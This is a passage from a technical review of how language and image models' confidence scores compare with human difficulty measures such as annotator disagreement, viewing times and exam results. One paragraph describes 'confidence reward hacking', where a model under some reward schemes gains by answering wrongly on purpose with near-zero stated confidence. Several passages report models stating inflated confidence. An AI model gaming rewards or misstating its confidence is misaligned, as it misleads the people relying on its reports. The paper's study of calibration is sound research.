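| ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H are weak but statistically significant, so Mendes and colleagues go too far in concluding that human and model uncertainty do not correlate. Crowded scores also lower a linear correlation, so 0.22 may understate how closely the human and model rankings agree. The CIFAR-N result is harder to explain. Having few annotators lowers a correlation, but ImageNet-16H has equally few, yet its correlation was the highest. Its added noise probably widened its range of difficulty, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

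Other methods of estimating uncertainty hardly helped. On CIFAR-10H, averaging several networks gave a correlation of 0.21 between model and human uncertainty, and correcting the probabilities after training gave 0.24. The correlation was only 0.03 among images that people labelled correctly and the network did not, which are the images where a human check would be most useful.

Training on human answers brought the biggest improvement, which suggests that single labels cause part of the mismatch. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found a similar effect on CIFAR-S, whose annotators gave probabilities for up to two likely classes and ruled out impossible ones. Networks trained on the full human distributions were consistently more confident about images that people found clear than about those that people found uncertain. This pattern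 largely disappeared when the networks learned only the majority label. The difference is partly a direct result of the training targets, because the human distributions assign lower confidence to training images that people found uncertain.

Peterson and colleagues tested networks on images left out of training. Networks trained on human answers were much less confident in their wrong predictions and only slightly less confident in their right ones. Their second most likely class also matched people's second choice more often, by about five percentage points.

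### Viewing time and response time

Mayo and colleagues measured an image's difficulty as the shortest exposure at which half of viewers recognise it. This reflects effort rather than disagreement. Seven people saw each image at each of six exposures, 42 people in all, so these scores are noisy too. An image that 60% of people would recognise at a given exposure has a 29% chance of being recognised by fewer than half of a group of seven.

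In the laboratory, people given ten seconds were almost perfect even on the hardest images, while most networks were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognize. Because people eventually agree about these images, even an ideal classifier's confidence would reveal almost nothing about how long people need to view them. If an ordinary network's confidence falls on images that take people longer, that reflects the network's limitations as well as any similarity to human vision.

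Mayo and colleagues tested C-score, prediction depth and the size of the smallest pixel change that causes a misclassification, all with ResNet-50. They did not test softmax confidence. Images that people needed to view for longer were learned later in training, had predictions that settled in later layers and took smaller pixel changes to misclassify. The last result is the closest to a test of the margin, because an image near the decision boundary generally needs a smaller change to cross it. But it covers only correctly classified images, and distance in pixels is not the same as the difference between logits.

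Together, the three measures sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. The paper's introduction says they account for about half of the variance in difficulty, but this accuracy figure does not establish that.

Response times can reflect more than recognition. The search times that *How hard can it be?* collected for 11,540 photographs could depend on clutter and on the number, size and position of the objects. In CIFAR-10H, the response time includes the time spent finding the right name among the ten around the image.

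Two measures taken from the same people do not correlate perfectly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.55 between response time and the entropy of people's answers for handwritten-style digits. About half of the judgements had an entropy near zero, but the rest covered a wide range, which should make the correlation easier to detect than in ordinary photographs. The correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 for model scores look less poor compared with 0.55 than with a perfect 1, although the images and tasks differ.

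*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compares human response times with a network's processing time. The network processes each image in up to five steps and learns how much weight to give the prediction from each step. Training penalizes later steps, so the network relies on them mainly when they reduce its error enough to outweigh the penalty. It used more steps when part of an image was covered, even though it had never trained on covered images.

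On CIFAR-10H, both people and the network were fastest on cars and slowest on deer. Butkus and colleagues also found that human and network times correlated across individual images, and part of this correlation remained after they controlled for image difficulty. The network's processing time may therefore capture some human effort that ordinary difficulty measures miss, but this result is about the number of steps the network used, not its softmax confidence.

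## Language models compared with annotators and exam results

People often disagree about what a sentence means, and exam boards know how many candidates got each question wrong. Researchers can therefore compare softmax scores on text with two measures of difficulty that are rarely available for photographs. The scores correlate weakly with both, with most correlations below 0.4.

### Annotators who disagree about sentences

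Mickus and colleagues started with natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained classifiers on two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, and tested them on ChaosNLI, which adds many more human judgements for some sentence pairs. They measured disagreement mainly by the entropy of the labels people chose.

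The smaller-model pool held 24 versions of the text model BERT of different sizes, each trained on the full training set. The 1B pool started from five language models with about a billion parameters each: OLMo, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Falcon and BLOOM. The researchers split each training set into five parts and trained each model separately on each part, producing 25 classifiers per training set.

They compared human entropy with 11 indicators computed from these pools. Six can be computed without knowing the correct label. Two of these measure how far the models' votes are split, and one averages the entropy of the models' softmax outputs. The other three give the average size of a conformal prediction set, which contains every label above a probability threshold chosen so that the set usually includes the correct one. The remaining five indicators treat the majority human label as correct.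 They include the share of models that fail, the probability that the models assigned to labels other than the correct one during training, and measures of how early the right answer appears.

Averaged softmax entropy is the closest of the 11 indicators to top-class confidence. With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.04. The table lists Spearman correlations with human entropy for five of the indicators.

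| Indicator | Uses the correct label | SNLI, smaller models | SNLI, 1B | MNLI, smaller models | MNLI, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged softmax entropy | no | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Entropy of the models' votes | no | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Conformal set size, 10% tolerance | no | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Share of models that fail | yes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Probability withheld from the correct label | yes | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

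On SNLI, averaged entropy matched people better than the votes did, so the probabilities held information that the models' chosen labels did not. On MNLI, averaged entropy was useless in the smaller-model pool. Several of the label-free correlations for that pool are slightly below zero, although the paper describes all the correlations as positive and significant.

Training may partly explain the collapse on MNLI. For MNLI, the researchers used a learning rate of one millionth, far below the software's default, which they kept for SNLI. Some of the smaller networks may have learned the task poorly, in which case their entropy would carry little information about any sentence. The two pools are also hard to compare because they differ in design, amount of training data and number of passes through that data.

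### Confident failures that look easy

Indicators that use the correct label usually did better because the others can give a confident success and a confident failure the same score. Suppose the majority label for a sentence pair is "neutral". If every model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly, averaged entropy is 0.11 and no model fails. If every model gives "contradiction" 0.98 instead, averaged entropy is still 0.11 but every model fails. As the failure rate increases, averaged entropy therefore rises and then falls, with its peak at intermediate rates, where the models spread probability more evenly across the labels.

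Mickus and colleagues checked this by splitting the sentence pairs by whether most models got them right. The table gives the correlation between averaged entropy and the failure rate in each group.

| Collection and pool | Pairs most models got right | Pairs most models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, smaller models | 0.82 | −0.60 |
| SNLI, 1B | 0.88 | −0.56 |
| MNLI, smaller models | 0.78 | −0.52 |
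| MNLI, 1B | 0.74 | −0.54 |

For indicators based on votes, the pattern follows mostly from arithmetic. If 90% of the models choose the same label, 10% choose other labels, whether the majority is right or wrong. Softmax entropy doesn't have to behave this way, because each network's entropy could be high whenever its answer is wrong. The negative correlations show that these networks often had low entropy on wrong answers.

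The models' confident failures tend to fall on sentences that people disagree about. When an SNLI pair that most of the smaller models got wrong is compared with one that most got right, the first has greater human disagreement 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure is 67% for the 1B pool, and 58% and 61% for the two pools on MNLI. Label-free scores place many of these ambiguous pairs at the easy end, which is a ranking error.

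Indicators that use the correct label also have a built-in advantage in predicting annotator disagreement, because that label comes from the same annotators. If they split 52 to 48 between two labels, a network that confidently picks the second is marked wrong, although nearly half of the annotators agree with it. This happens often when the split is close and never when the annotators are unanimous.

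### Training on the spread of human labels

One possible fix is to train classifiers on soft labels, which record the spread of human answers. This strengthened the match with people on photographs. Mickus and colleagues tried it on DynaSent, a set of sentences that five people each marked as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. They removed every sentence that anyone had called mixed, then balanced the other three classes, leaving about 32,000 training examples.

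| Indicator | Smaller models, majority labels | Smaller models, soft labels | 1B, majority labels | 1B, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged softmax entropy | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Entropy of the models' votes | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Probability withheld from the correct label | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In the 1B pool, soft labels raised the correlation of averaged entropy with human entropy from 0.12 to 0.20. The votes changed much less, as one would expect if soft labels mainly alter how much probability the losing labels receive. When the researchers repeated the experiment on about 84,000 examples without removing or balancing anything, the gain for averaged entropy was almost the same, from 0.13 to 0.21. The smaller models gained little in either experiment.

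Even 0.20 is a low correlation, but five annotators give a noisy standard, as small groups did for photographs. Mickus and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with testing only two sources of human judgements and leaving out other signs of doubt, such as annotators' reports of being unsure. They also did not tune each model for its task, and they expect more accurate models to match people better. However, they argue that a useful indicator of difficulty should also work with ordinary models.

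### Difficulty inferred from who answers what

In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks chose the right label more often on items that people found easy. Mickus and colleagues contrast their own results with this earlier finding, but they describe it as a match between human difficulty and the probability that models assign.

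Their measure of difficulty comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how hard a question is and how able each candidate is at the same time. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) sets out a common version, the Rasch model, which can be written as

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The curve is the same one that turns a margin into a confidence score, but its input is ability minus difficulty instead of the margin. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

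The method is most useful when different people answer different questions. Suppose candidates with an ability of 1 get question X right 70% of the time, while candidates with an ability of −1 get question Y right 60% of the time. Solving the formula gives a difficulty of 0.15 for X and −1.41 for Y. Question Y is much easier, although a smaller share of its candidates answered correctly. Nobody knows the abilities in advance, so the software searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the recorded answers most likely.

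Lalor and colleagues used a fuller version that adds two numbers per item, one for how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones and one, c, for the chance of guessing the right answer. With c = 0.25, a candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

They took difficulties for 180 SNLI sentence pairs from an earlier study and estimated difficulties for 134 phrases from film reviews. Each set was based on answers from about 1,000 online workers. In the easiest inference example in their paper, with a difficulty of −2.74, the first sentence describes a little girl eating a sucker and the second a child eating candy. In a harder one, at 0.51, people are watching a tournament in a stadium, and the reader has to decide whether they could be sitting outside on the grass. The official answer is contradiction, but some stadiums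 have lawn seating.

Lalor and colleagues trained three kinds of network on samples ranging from 100 examples to the full training sets, then fitted a statistical model to predict which items each network would get right. The networks had better odds of getting easier items right at every training size, and those odds improved faster for easy items as training data was added. On phrases from film reviews, two of the three networks got worse at the hardest items as the training set grew. The researchers suggest that these phrases may be more subjective, with people split over whether they are positive or negative.

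The two papers agree more than they appear to. The earlier result concerns whether answers are right or wrong, and the share of models that answered incorrectly also correlated with human disagreement on SNLI, at 0.40 in the smaller-model pool. Neither result depends on a network being less confident on the items it gets wrong. Lalor and colleagues report contour plots but no correlation, so we can't compare how strong the two relationships are.

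### What confidence means for a generated answer

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a short list of labels. A language model that writes its answer applies softmax at every step over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers turn the resulting probabilities into a confidence score in at least three ways.

First-token probability, which suits multiple-choice questions, is the probability the model gives each option letter at the start of its answer. Several tokens can stand for the same letter, such as "B" with and without a space before it, and *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) keeps the most likely one. Because the order of the options also affects the probabilities, *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) gives the model each question with its options in ten random orders, and uses how often the model's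 choice changes as a second sign of uncertainty.

For longer answers, researchers often average the log probabilities of the generated tokens. A third approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "95%". That number is also generated text, so it need not match any of the probabilities used to produce the answer.

The three scores can rank the same questions differently. The probabilities in this example are invented.

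| Question | Tokens of the answer | First-token probability | Average log-probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | "George" 0.60, "Eliot" 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.26 | 95% |
| When did the Seven Years' War end? | "In" 0.95, "17" 0.90, "63" 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.32 | 95% |

The second answer has the higher first-token probability, the first has the higher average log-probability, and the model's stated confidence is the same for both. The low probability of "George" may reflect doubt about wording, not about the author, because the model could have begun with Eliot's real name, Mary Ann Evans. The doubt about the date appears only in the last token. If the model had written the second answer as a full sentence with five more words, each at 0.99, its average would rise to −0.13, above the first answer's, but the date would be no more certain.

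*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the entropy of a single next token does not reliably indicate how hard a mathematics problem is, although entropy over a whole response usually does. A small predictor trained on the model's internal state gave nearly the same difficulty estimate throughout a solution.

### Medical licensing exams

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) compared first-token scores with the results of real candidates on two American exams. The difficulty values come from the share of candidates who answered correctly for the USMLE, which licenses doctors, and from a Rasch model for the PANCE, which certifies physician assistants. Thirteen openly available models answered 466 USMLE questions and 370 PANCE questions, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities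 of the option letters to sum to one.

The table summarises the Spearman correlations with human difficulty across the 13 models, ignoring their signs. The median is the middle model's result.

| Score | USMLE, median | USMLE, range | PANCE, median | PANCE, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the official answer | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Gap between the two largest probabilities | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.38 |
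| Entropy of the option probabilities | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Whether the model was right | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.27 |

A typical model's probabilities tracked how difficult questions are for people better than its right and wrong answers did, probably because a right-or-wrong score sorts questions into only two groups. The match is still modest, similar to the correlations of about 0.27 between top-class confidence and human judgements of photographs.

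Knowing the official answer hardly helped, which is surprising given the results on sentence pairs. The first two rows of the table are nearly the same, and for most individual models they differ by less than 0.01. This would be expected of a model that gets almost everything right, because it would usually give the official answer the largest probability. The similarity is harder to explain for weak models, whose confident mistakes should make the two scores differ. The first row may therefore contain the probability of the chosen option instead of the official one.

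Larger models did not track human difficulty better. On the USMLE, the entropy of GPT-OSS 120B had a correlation of 0.001 with human difficulty, while Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest correlation at 0.287. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a good stand-in for human candidates must be competent enough to struggle with the same questions but not so good that it answers nearly all of them correctly. How they read the probabilities may also matter. They let models that reason before answering write up to 512 tokens, then took the score from the letter after "Answer:". By then the written reasoning has usually settled the choice, so the letter may be almost certain for easy and hard questions alike.

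Asking a model directly which of two questions is harder worked better. Gemma 4 31B compared each question with about 40 others, and the resulting ranking correlated with human difficulty at 0.42 on the USMLE and 0.44 on the PANCE. The two methods weren't tested on quite equal terms, because the model saw the official answers when it judged the questions but not when it answered them.

The researchers then combined the scores to predict the difficulty of 201 USMLE questions and 158 PANCE questions that they had held back. Simple features such as question length gave correlations of 0.23 for USMLE and 0.10 for PANCE. Adding the models' responses raised these to 0.38 and 0.40, so confidence carries information about what people find hard. But adding the same responses to a predictor that already used the pairwise judgements raised the correlations only from 0.43 to 0.45 and from 0.45 to 0.48,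 and both gains were within sampling error.

The USMLE questions have been public since 2024, so some of the models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorised an answer can be very confident about a question that most candidates get wrong. The PANCE difficulty values were never public, and the similar results on that exam suggest that memorised difficulty values do not explain the link between confidence and difficulty.

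### Concentration after reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured how this changes the entropy of Pythia 2.8B's probabilities for the first token of its response to each prompt. The entropy fell with every pass, so the probability became concentrated on fewer tokens.

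His explanation is that the model supplies its own training examples. It is most likely to produce the tokens it already favours, and when an answer earns a positive reward, training raises the probability of the tokens in it. The effect also spreads to other prompts. An update to the last layer changes the logits for another prompt in proportion to the product of the two prompts' feature vectors:

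change in logits for x′ ∝ reward × (y − p) × (x · x′)

Here x and x′ are the two feature vectors, y is 1 for the token the model produced and 0 for the rest, and p holds the softmax probabilities before the update. If x · x′ is positive, the token that gains most is the same for both prompts, regardless of the second prompt's content. In Pythia, feature vectors from different texts had an average cosine of 0.61, so with vectors of equal length, a typical second prompt would receive about 61% of the first prompt's change. The formula leaves out the changes to all the earlier layers, which can distinguish between prompts much better.

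There are signs that reinforcement learning sharpens some prompts more than others. If it sharpened them all equally, the ranking would barely change. Tomihari split the training data by reward and ran one pass of training, after which average entropy was 1.5 for the high-reward group and 2.4 for the low-reward group. He concludes that the highly rewarded examples account for most of the concentration. Uneven sharpening could reorder prompts and make the ranking better or worse. It might improve the ranking if the rewarded answers are also the correct ones.

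His experiment can't settle this, because it measured entropy without checking whether the answers were right. Many of the prompts also had no single right answer. One was a request to describe two children playing with a ball on a beach, and low entropy on the first word of such a description reflects a habitual opening rather than knowledge.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) provides evidence that confidence scores can still give a useful ranking. Nguyen tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all listed in the paper as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows how well average log-probability ranks errors, measured by AUROC, on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

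| Model | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.678 | 0.717 |

All six values are well above chance (0.5). Nguyen also trained a predictor on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions. It did about as well as log-probability on that set but dropped to an average of 0.546 on TriviaQA. The MMLU-Pro scores may be slightly too low because another language model had to grade between 74% and 97% of those answers, and two such graders disagreed on 13% of a sample. Grading errors tend to blur the difference between right and wrong answers.

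An AUROC near 0.7 has limited practical value. On MMLU-Pro, the three models averaged 35.8% accuracy and a large commercial model scored 78.7%. Passing the least confident fifth of the questions to the large model raised accuracy to 45.3%, but passing a random fifth would have raised it to about 44.4%. Passing the least confident three fifths raised accuracy to 65.1%, compared with about 61.5% for a random three fifths.

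In these results, average log-probability still ranks answers usefully after reinforcement learning. Testing whether it ranks them as well as it did before would require scores from the same models at both stages.

### The numbers that models state

A language model's stated confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than its token probabilities do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, then showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The stated level predicted correctness less well than the recorded probability did.

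Part of that weakness may come from ties. Even if a model spread 1,000 answers evenly over ten confidence levels, about one pair in ten would share a level, and uneven use produces more ties. When the same models could later decline to answer, stated confidence and the probability each helped to predict their choices even after the researchers controlled for the other, so stated confidence was more than a coarse copy of the probability.

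Models also state very high confidence in their answers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked several models to answer multiple-choice and open-ended questions and give a numerical confidence for each answer. The average stated confidence can be estimated from their figures by adding a model's accuracy and expected calibration error. If the model is overconfident at every level, the average equals that sum; otherwise, it is at most that sum.

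| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | multiple choice | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.96 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-4B | open-ended | 0.303 | 0.630 | 0.93 | 0.645 |
| GPT-4.1 | multiple choice | 0.720 | 0.263 | 0.98 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | open-ended | 0.672 | 0.277 | 0.95 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | multiple choice | 0.663 | 0.241 | 0.90 | 0.689 |
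| DeepSeek-V3 | open-ended | 0.583 | 0.285 | 0.87 | 0.712 |

When average stated confidence is this close to one, most individual values must be too, so they crowd near one much as softmax scores do. If Qwen3-4B's average on multiple-choice questions was 0.96, at least 80% of its answers must have had a stated confidence above 0.8, because a larger share of lower values would pull the average below 0.96. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives at least 91%. Averages don't show whether a model keeps repeating a few round numbers, such as 90% and 95%. Checking that would require counting how often it gives each number.

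Wang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by asking for a list of possible answers with probabilities that add up to one. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, the calibration error fell from 0.263 to 0.136 and the AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760. Asking the model to consider alternatives therefore improved the order of its scores as well as their size.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no incentive to report its confidence accurately. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it claims 60% or 99% confidence. Although this scheme favours no particular confidence level, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places it at the overconfident end of a range of possible rewards, because it is the limit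 of schemes that penalise overconfidence less and less.

One alternative makes the reward depend on the stated confidence c, giving 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. Claiming 95% confidence when the true chance is 60% lowers the expected reward by (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.12. Without the leading 1 in the reward for a right answer, the best expected reward for an honest attempt at p = 0.6 would be −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero would get almost 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and prove which schemes avoid it.

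Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this kind of reward, which allows a comparison of stated confidence before and after reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.425 | 0.318 | 0.658 | 0.624 |
| Open-ended | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.645 | 0.742 |

The training improved calibration on both kinds of question, but it improved the ranking of right and wrong answers on open-ended questions and made it slightly worse on multiple choice. When the model instead stated a full set of probabilities, the training raised the AUROC on both kinds, from 0.670 to 0.705 and from 0.681 to 0.748.

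## Other difficulty measures taken from models

Few datasets come with human judgements of difficulty, so researchers often compare confidence with measures computed from models. These measures agree with one another much better than confidence agrees with human judgements. But many of them share training data, labels or even softmax outputs with the classifier they are used to check, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

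### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which guesses based on a network's internal representations stop changing. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) make each layer's guess by finding the 30 training images whose representations at that layer are closest to the new image's and taking their most common label. Suppose the guesses at the input and after each of five layers are plane, bird, plane, bird, bird and bird, and the network's answer is bird. The guesses match the answer from layer 3 onward, so the prediction depth is 3.

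This measure needs only one trained network and no label for the image itself. The main burden is storing the whole training set's representations at every layer and searching them for each image.

Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with low depth had larger final margins, were more often correct, and more often stayed the same after retraining on a different part of the data. Depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the log of the gap between the top two logits, with both averaged over 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, so it accounts for about half of the variation in the log gap. The correlation is probably weaker within a single network, because averaging removes noise from both quantities. The gap ignores the other classes, but it is close to the margin used so far when one rival class is well ahead of the rest.

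Like top-class confidence, prediction depth can make a consistent mistake look easy. Baldock and colleagues compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was left out. Birds in flight against a blue background had a low depth when left out, because even the early layers grouped them with planes. When they were in the training set with the label "bird", their depth was high. Ostriches showed the reverse pattern, because their early representations resembled those of other birds but later layers moved them towards a wrong class.

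For the 100 images with the most extreme version of the ostrich pattern, the nearest-neighbour guess after layer 4 was right 98% of the time, against 25% for the full network. Part of this improvement comes from the selection itself, which favoured images whose early representations already matched their labels during training.

### Training with tiny margins

Baldock and colleagues also tried to lower the margin directly. They replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss that falls to zero as soon as the correct class has the largest logit, so nothing pushes the margin higher. They also trained with very small steps computed from the whole training set instead of from small random batches. This is slow, so they used only 4,096 images of horses and deer. An appendix to *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* gives the results for each change separately. The last column is calculated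 from the average gap with the two-class softmax formula.

| Loss and batches | Accuracy | Average gap between logits | Confidence at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, small batches | 87.6% | 16 | 0.9999999 |
| Cross-entropy, whole training set | 86.7% | 11 | 0.99998 |
| Hinge loss, small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.515 |
| Hinge loss, whole training set | 69.5% | 0.0002 | 0.50005 |

Only the network with both changes separated the classes late enough that its prediction depths would be very high. This fits the idea that small margins and late predictions go together, but doesn't show that one causes the other. The hinge loss with small batches cut the gap by a factor of more than 250 without separating the classes as late. The network with both changes had also learned much less, since guessing would give 50% accuracy and its hidden layers were only slightly better than those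 of an untrained network. Baldock and colleagues say that many unknown factors may have contributed.

Rescaling the last layer also shows that the size of the margin can't determine depth. Multiplying the layer's weights by 100 would multiply every logit gap by 100 (if the layer adds no constants), but it wouldn't change the hidden representations, so nearly all the nearest-neighbour guesses would stay the same.

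### C-score

The C-score, or consistency score, is the share of networks that classify an example correctly after training without it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, average this share over training sets of different sizes. An ordinary chair scores high because even a small training set contains similar chairs, while a throne made of swords scores low because few other training images help a network recognise it.

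Estimating the score for every CIFAR-10 image separately would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues reduced the number by training each network on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest. They trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set, for a total of 18,000. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so about 600 networks were trained without any given image.

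C-scores can also crowd together. Models trained on a large training set classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly nearly every time, while models trained on a small one misclassify many of them nearly every time. Averaging over the nine training-set sizes spreads the scores out, because two images that both reach 100% accuracy at the largest size may differ at smaller ones.

### Forgetting events

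A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies a training example that it previously got right. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count these events by checking each example whenever it comes up in training. If an example's results are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, it has one forgetting event. Examples the network never learns count as forgotten infinitely often. The count takes one training run and almost no extra computation, but it misses any changes between an example's appearances.

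Forgetting counts tie far more often than confidence does. In CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs, so about a tenth of all pairs of images tie at zero. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was 91.7%, so about 84% of pairs tie at zero. The count also doesn't reflect when the network learned an image, so an image learned in the first pass and one learned near the end both score zero if the network never forgets them.

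### Averaging confidence over training

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the softmax confidence in the true class for every training example after each epoch and takes the average. This avoids most of the crowding near one at the end of training.

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.908 |
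| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.638 |

The final scores tie, but the averages differ by 0.27. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first three epochs, when the scores were still in the range where softmax responds strongly to the margin. If confidence jumps from near zero to near one in a single epoch, the average is the share of epochs after the jump. The average therefore mostly measures how early the network learned the example.

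Further training brings the averages closer together. After 95 more epochs with both images scoring almost 1, the averages would be 0.995 and 0.982. But the difference shrinks only in inverse proportion to the total number of epochs, and the order stays the same. Averaging helps less with images that the network learns during the first epoch, because they have almost no low early scores to tell them apart.

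Jiang and colleagues tested how closely such averages reproduce the C-score's ranking. On CIFAR-10, true-class confidence averaged from the start of training reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with the C-score, and it required one training run instead of thousands. Averages correlated more strongly than confidence at a single epoch. Top-class confidence, which ignores the label, did only slightly worse when averaged the same way. Softmax outputs during training therefore contain considerable information about difficulty, even if it is hard to see in the final scores.

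Swayamdipta and colleagues also record how much each example's confidence varies between epochs. A low average with little variation often indicates a wrong label, while high variation marks examples on which the network's answer keeps changing. They trained a language model on WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a gap and two words to choose from. Training on only the third of the examples with the highest variation gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set. The average alone can't identify these high-variation examples, because a confidence that stays at 0.5 has the same average as one that alternates between 0 and 1.

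Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested 13 difficulty measures by planting hard examples in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some had wrong labels or added noise, some came from another dataset, and others were shifted or magnified. Measures that track probabilities or logits through training found the planted examples best overall and ranked examples consistently from run to run. The best measure still depended on the type of problem. Distance from typical features, for example, did very well when the wrong labels were plausible, such as "truck" for a car. These tests only divide examples into planted and ordinary ones, so they give little evidence of how well a measure ranks ordinary images.

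### Failure and disagreement across models

Population-based difficulty is the failure rate across a group of models. Bao and colleagues used it as a standard for language models. In *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) gathered answers from at least ten systems on each of 18 benchmarks, with 156 systems on CIFAR-10. They compared average error with item response theory, the exam-board method described earlier, which gives less weight to systems that fail easy items but solve hard ones.

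The measure takes little computation if the answers already exist, but scoring a new example means running every model again. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore trained predictors to estimate difficulty from the example itself. These worked well on most of the image collections but poorly on CIFAR-10. *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency* (2022) likewise reports that image features alone explain little of the C-score.

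Benchmark developers still measure difficulty this way. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a test of language models on traditional Chinese medicine, selects its hard questions with the formula D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ, where μ is the average score of 14 models. It describes σ as the variance, though the symbol usually means the standard deviation. For questions scored right or wrong, using the variance correctly ranks a question that no model solved as harder than a question that one model solved. Using the standard deviation would reverse that order, because the unsolved question would have a D of 1 and the other a D of 1.06.

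The confusion score measures uncertainty and disagreement without using labels. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues, in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, average the softmax probabilities of several networks, take the entropy of the result, and average that entropy over training. If one network gives "plane" a probability of 1 and another gives "bird" a probability of 1, each has an entropy of zero, but their average is split evenly between the two classes and has an entropy of 0.69. The score can therefore reveal a confident mistake if the networks disagree about it, but not if they all make the same one.

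Albiero and colleagues computed the score from three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Eighteen other models, including much larger ones, also made more errors on images with higher scores. Small networks can therefore be used to find, with little compute, images that are hard for large networks. The result also suggests that networks of different designs share many weaknesses.

### Distance from typical features

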